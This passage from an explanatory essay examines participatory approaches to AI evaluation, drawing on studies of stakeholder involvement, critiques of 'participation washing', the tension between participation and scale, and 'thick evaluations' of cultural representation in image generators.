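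| Question | The library consults its users | Users own the process |
|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | To get a test that predicts complaints | Because users have a right to shape a public service |
| What is on the table? | The wording of the criteria | What to test, and whether to have an assistant at all |
| Who is involved? | People the library picks | People whom users' groups choose |
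| What form does it take? | One workshop or survey | Regular meetings whose decisions bind the library |

A project can sit at different points on different rows. People may spend hours in workshops openly discussing criteria that the organisation is free to ignore. In STELA, for example, participants discussed the chatbot's replies at length, but the researchers chose the conversations and wrote the rules.

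Delgado and colleagues used the framework to code 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI systems. Most of the projects only consulted people:

- eight involved stakeholders in shaping the system's scope and purpose;
- eight let them comment on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds;
- none let them rule out AI as a solution;
- in 74, the project's leaders chose the participants;
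- of the 68 that elicited preferences or values, 57 met their participants only once.

The interviewees attributed this to deadlines, funding and managers' targets. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if the exercise exploits people, reinforces existing inequalities among them, or replaces something more meaningful. They ask each project to state in advance how much authority participants will have, but they don't claim that every project should hand over ownership.

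*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, seems to give a different picture. In these projects, people most often helped formulate the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, and seldom helped develop or train the model. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, whereas Delgado and colleagues included papers from computing conferences that reported participatory methods of any kind. The atlas therefore shows that participants often help with evaluation in projects that take participation seriously, but not how many projects do. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, which may partly explain why the cases cluster in Europe and North America.

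Handing over authority doesn't settle disagreements among the people who receive it. If the library let its users decide by a simple vote, the 60 per cent would choose their own definition and the library would buy assistant A, which fails the minority more than half the time. The users would still need one of the rules in the first table, though they would choose it themselves, and perhaps some criteria that no vote can remove, such as a legal duty to serve people with disabilities. There is also little experience with the far end of the range. An article in Tech Policy Press on frameworks for participatory AI describes levels that rise to binding and then self-governing processes, and notes that nobody has yet achieved self-governance in a large-scale setting.

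### The objection that participation is no design fix

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look legitimate but gives them no real influence. They also distinguish three forms of participation.

*Participation as work* includes labelling images, solving the picture puzzles on websites and correcting a system's mistakes. Machine learning depends on this work, but much of it happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. Evaluation can also rely on unpaid work. For example, the civil society organisations that shaped the Samiksha health test received no payment.

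*Participation as consultation* consists of short projects such as workshops. Sloane and colleagues draw on architecture and urban planning, where some cities require workshops before they grant a permit. Experts can hold the workshop, ignore what people ask for and still get the permit. If a rule required every AI evaluation to include stakeholders, evaluators could likewise follow it and still ignore what stakeholders ask for.

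*Participation as justice* is a long-term partnership that addresses the structural causes of harm, for instance by giving people a means of redress. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well, because companies profit by spreading a product to new places at little extra cost. If a company consults people early on, their advice becomes less valuable as the product moves away from the setting they knew.

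Sloane and colleagues make this case through argument and examples from other fields, and don't measure how often consultation changes nothing. An organisation can supply some of that evidence about itself. The library could publish a list of what participants asked for, what it adopted, and why it refused the rest. If it refused every request that would have cost money, readers could see that from the list. Sloane and colleagues recommend something similar for whole fields, a searchable database of failed participation.

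Their remedies are also less sweeping than the title suggests. They want organisations to ask for consent, pay people for their work, design each consultation for its setting, and call something a partnership only if it lasts. A two-hour workshop on criteria can meet the standard for consultation if nobody presents it as shared control.

### Reusing definitions at scale

The most practical part of the objection is that participation conflicts with scale. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) identifies three differences between commercial AI and community-based methods. Commercial development centralises decisions that community projects spread among many people. Companies define their publics by calculation, for example as a segment of users, rather than working with communities that define themselves. They also value public input for what it improves, whereas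 the participatory tradition considers it valuable in itself.

The difficulty is greatest for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the age of foundation models* that participatory methods depend on context and that these models are disconnected from it by design. Unlike the library, which can invite its users to a meeting, a company testing a model that will end up in libraries, hospitals and toys has no list of people to invite.

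Young and colleagues nevertheless call the tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". Commercial AI could spread only because companies invested heavily in infrastructure, and Young and colleagues argue that participation needs its own infrastructure to spread. For evaluators, that might mean standing panels of paid community members or shared collections of tested definitions. In a separate commentary, Young adds that listening to affected communities directs developers towards problems people actually have. This gives companies a commercial reason to pay for participation, but only when someone can profit from solving those problems.

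Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the erasure workshops, propose a cheaper approach. Evaluators can concentrate in-depth work with stakeholders on the definition, then use it to build an instrument that can be applied automatically to any number of outputs, versions and products. If ten evaluations used the refined definition, payments to workshop participants would average about $170 per evaluation, not counting the researchers' time.

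This answers the objection about cost much better than the objection about power. Nguyen and colleagues use participatory methods "instrumentally rather than normatively", which Sloane and colleagues would call consultation. That can satisfy someone who wants participation because it produces better tests, but not someone who believes that affected people have a right to decide, however good the definition of success is.

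Reusing a definition also carries the risk that Sloane and colleagues describe, since people in the new setting might have drawn its boundaries differently. To check for this without repeating the whole process, evaluators could ask a dozen local people to label 40 outputs before the definition is used there, then compare their labels with those assigned under the definition. Frequent mismatches would mean that the new setting needs its own workshops.

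### Thick evaluations

Some researchers doubt that a reusable definition can capture certain concepts. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what the person meant by it. Most tests of AI-generated images are thin because they compare the objects in a picture with a reference. In a thick evaluation, people from the culture depicted explain what the picture means to them, and the result includes their reasons and disagreements.

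The researchers worked with 37 people, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote image-generator prompts about their own culture, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and commented alone on the resulting images. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. Participants then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours. Their comments fell under five headings.

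| Dimension | What people looked for | An example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a physical thing looks as it really does | Generators could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to this culture and not a neighbouring one | Clothes in a Pakistani scene looked more Arab |
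| Coherence | Whether the details belong together | People boated at a Sikh temple, where nobody does |
| Connotation | What the image suggests | Every man in the Pakistani images had a beard, which evoked a Western stereotype |

A tester can compare an image of the Lotus Tower with a photograph, but the later dimensions depend increasingly on knowledge that people struggle to put into words. When asked why an image was wrong, several participants could say only that it had "a vibe", which no scorer could apply as a criterion.

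Participants also disagreed about what the images were for. One thought that women in traditional dress rightly represented Pakistani culture, and another replied that at least one image in four could show a modern woman. A third said officials would want flattering pictures, "but we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. If they had rated the images from 1 to 5, the average would have been somewhere in the middle, and a developer might have concluded that the pictures were mediocre. Discussion shifted some views and filled gaps in people's knowledge, but did not always produce consensus.

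The workshops also show the risk of reusing a definition of success from one place in another. A participant from Kashmir explained that when an image generator adds women in hijabs to make its images more diverse, in her region it is just showing the majority. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim. A criterion that rewards diversity would need to define it differently in Kashmir than in London or even Delhi.

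The usual objection to thick evaluations is that they are hard to repeat. Nguyen and colleagues cite them as an example of methods that reveal what researchers overlook but are hard to use systematically at scale. Qadri and colleagues concede this but argue that it shows the limits of scale itself, because social worlds differ too much for one standard measure. That is a fair defence of the workshops as research, but it is less help to a developer deciding whether this month's model is better than last month's. If two groups of people judge the two models in separate workshops, any difference in their verdicts could come from the people. The developer could reduce this problem by showing one group unlabelled images from both models, but each new model would still need another workshop.

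Evaluators can also combine thick and thin methods. Qadri and colleagues want both, with thin tests for matters such as the Lotus Tower, but they haven't yet tested which dimensions suit which method. Some of their participants' complaints are easy to turn into counts. An evaluator could generate 100 images of Pakistani men and record how many have beards, or check how often women appear in modern dress. The count would be repeatable, but evaluators could have learned only from the discussion that it was worth making. People would still have to decide what share of men with beards is acceptable, and the workshop in Pakistan suggests that they might not agree.
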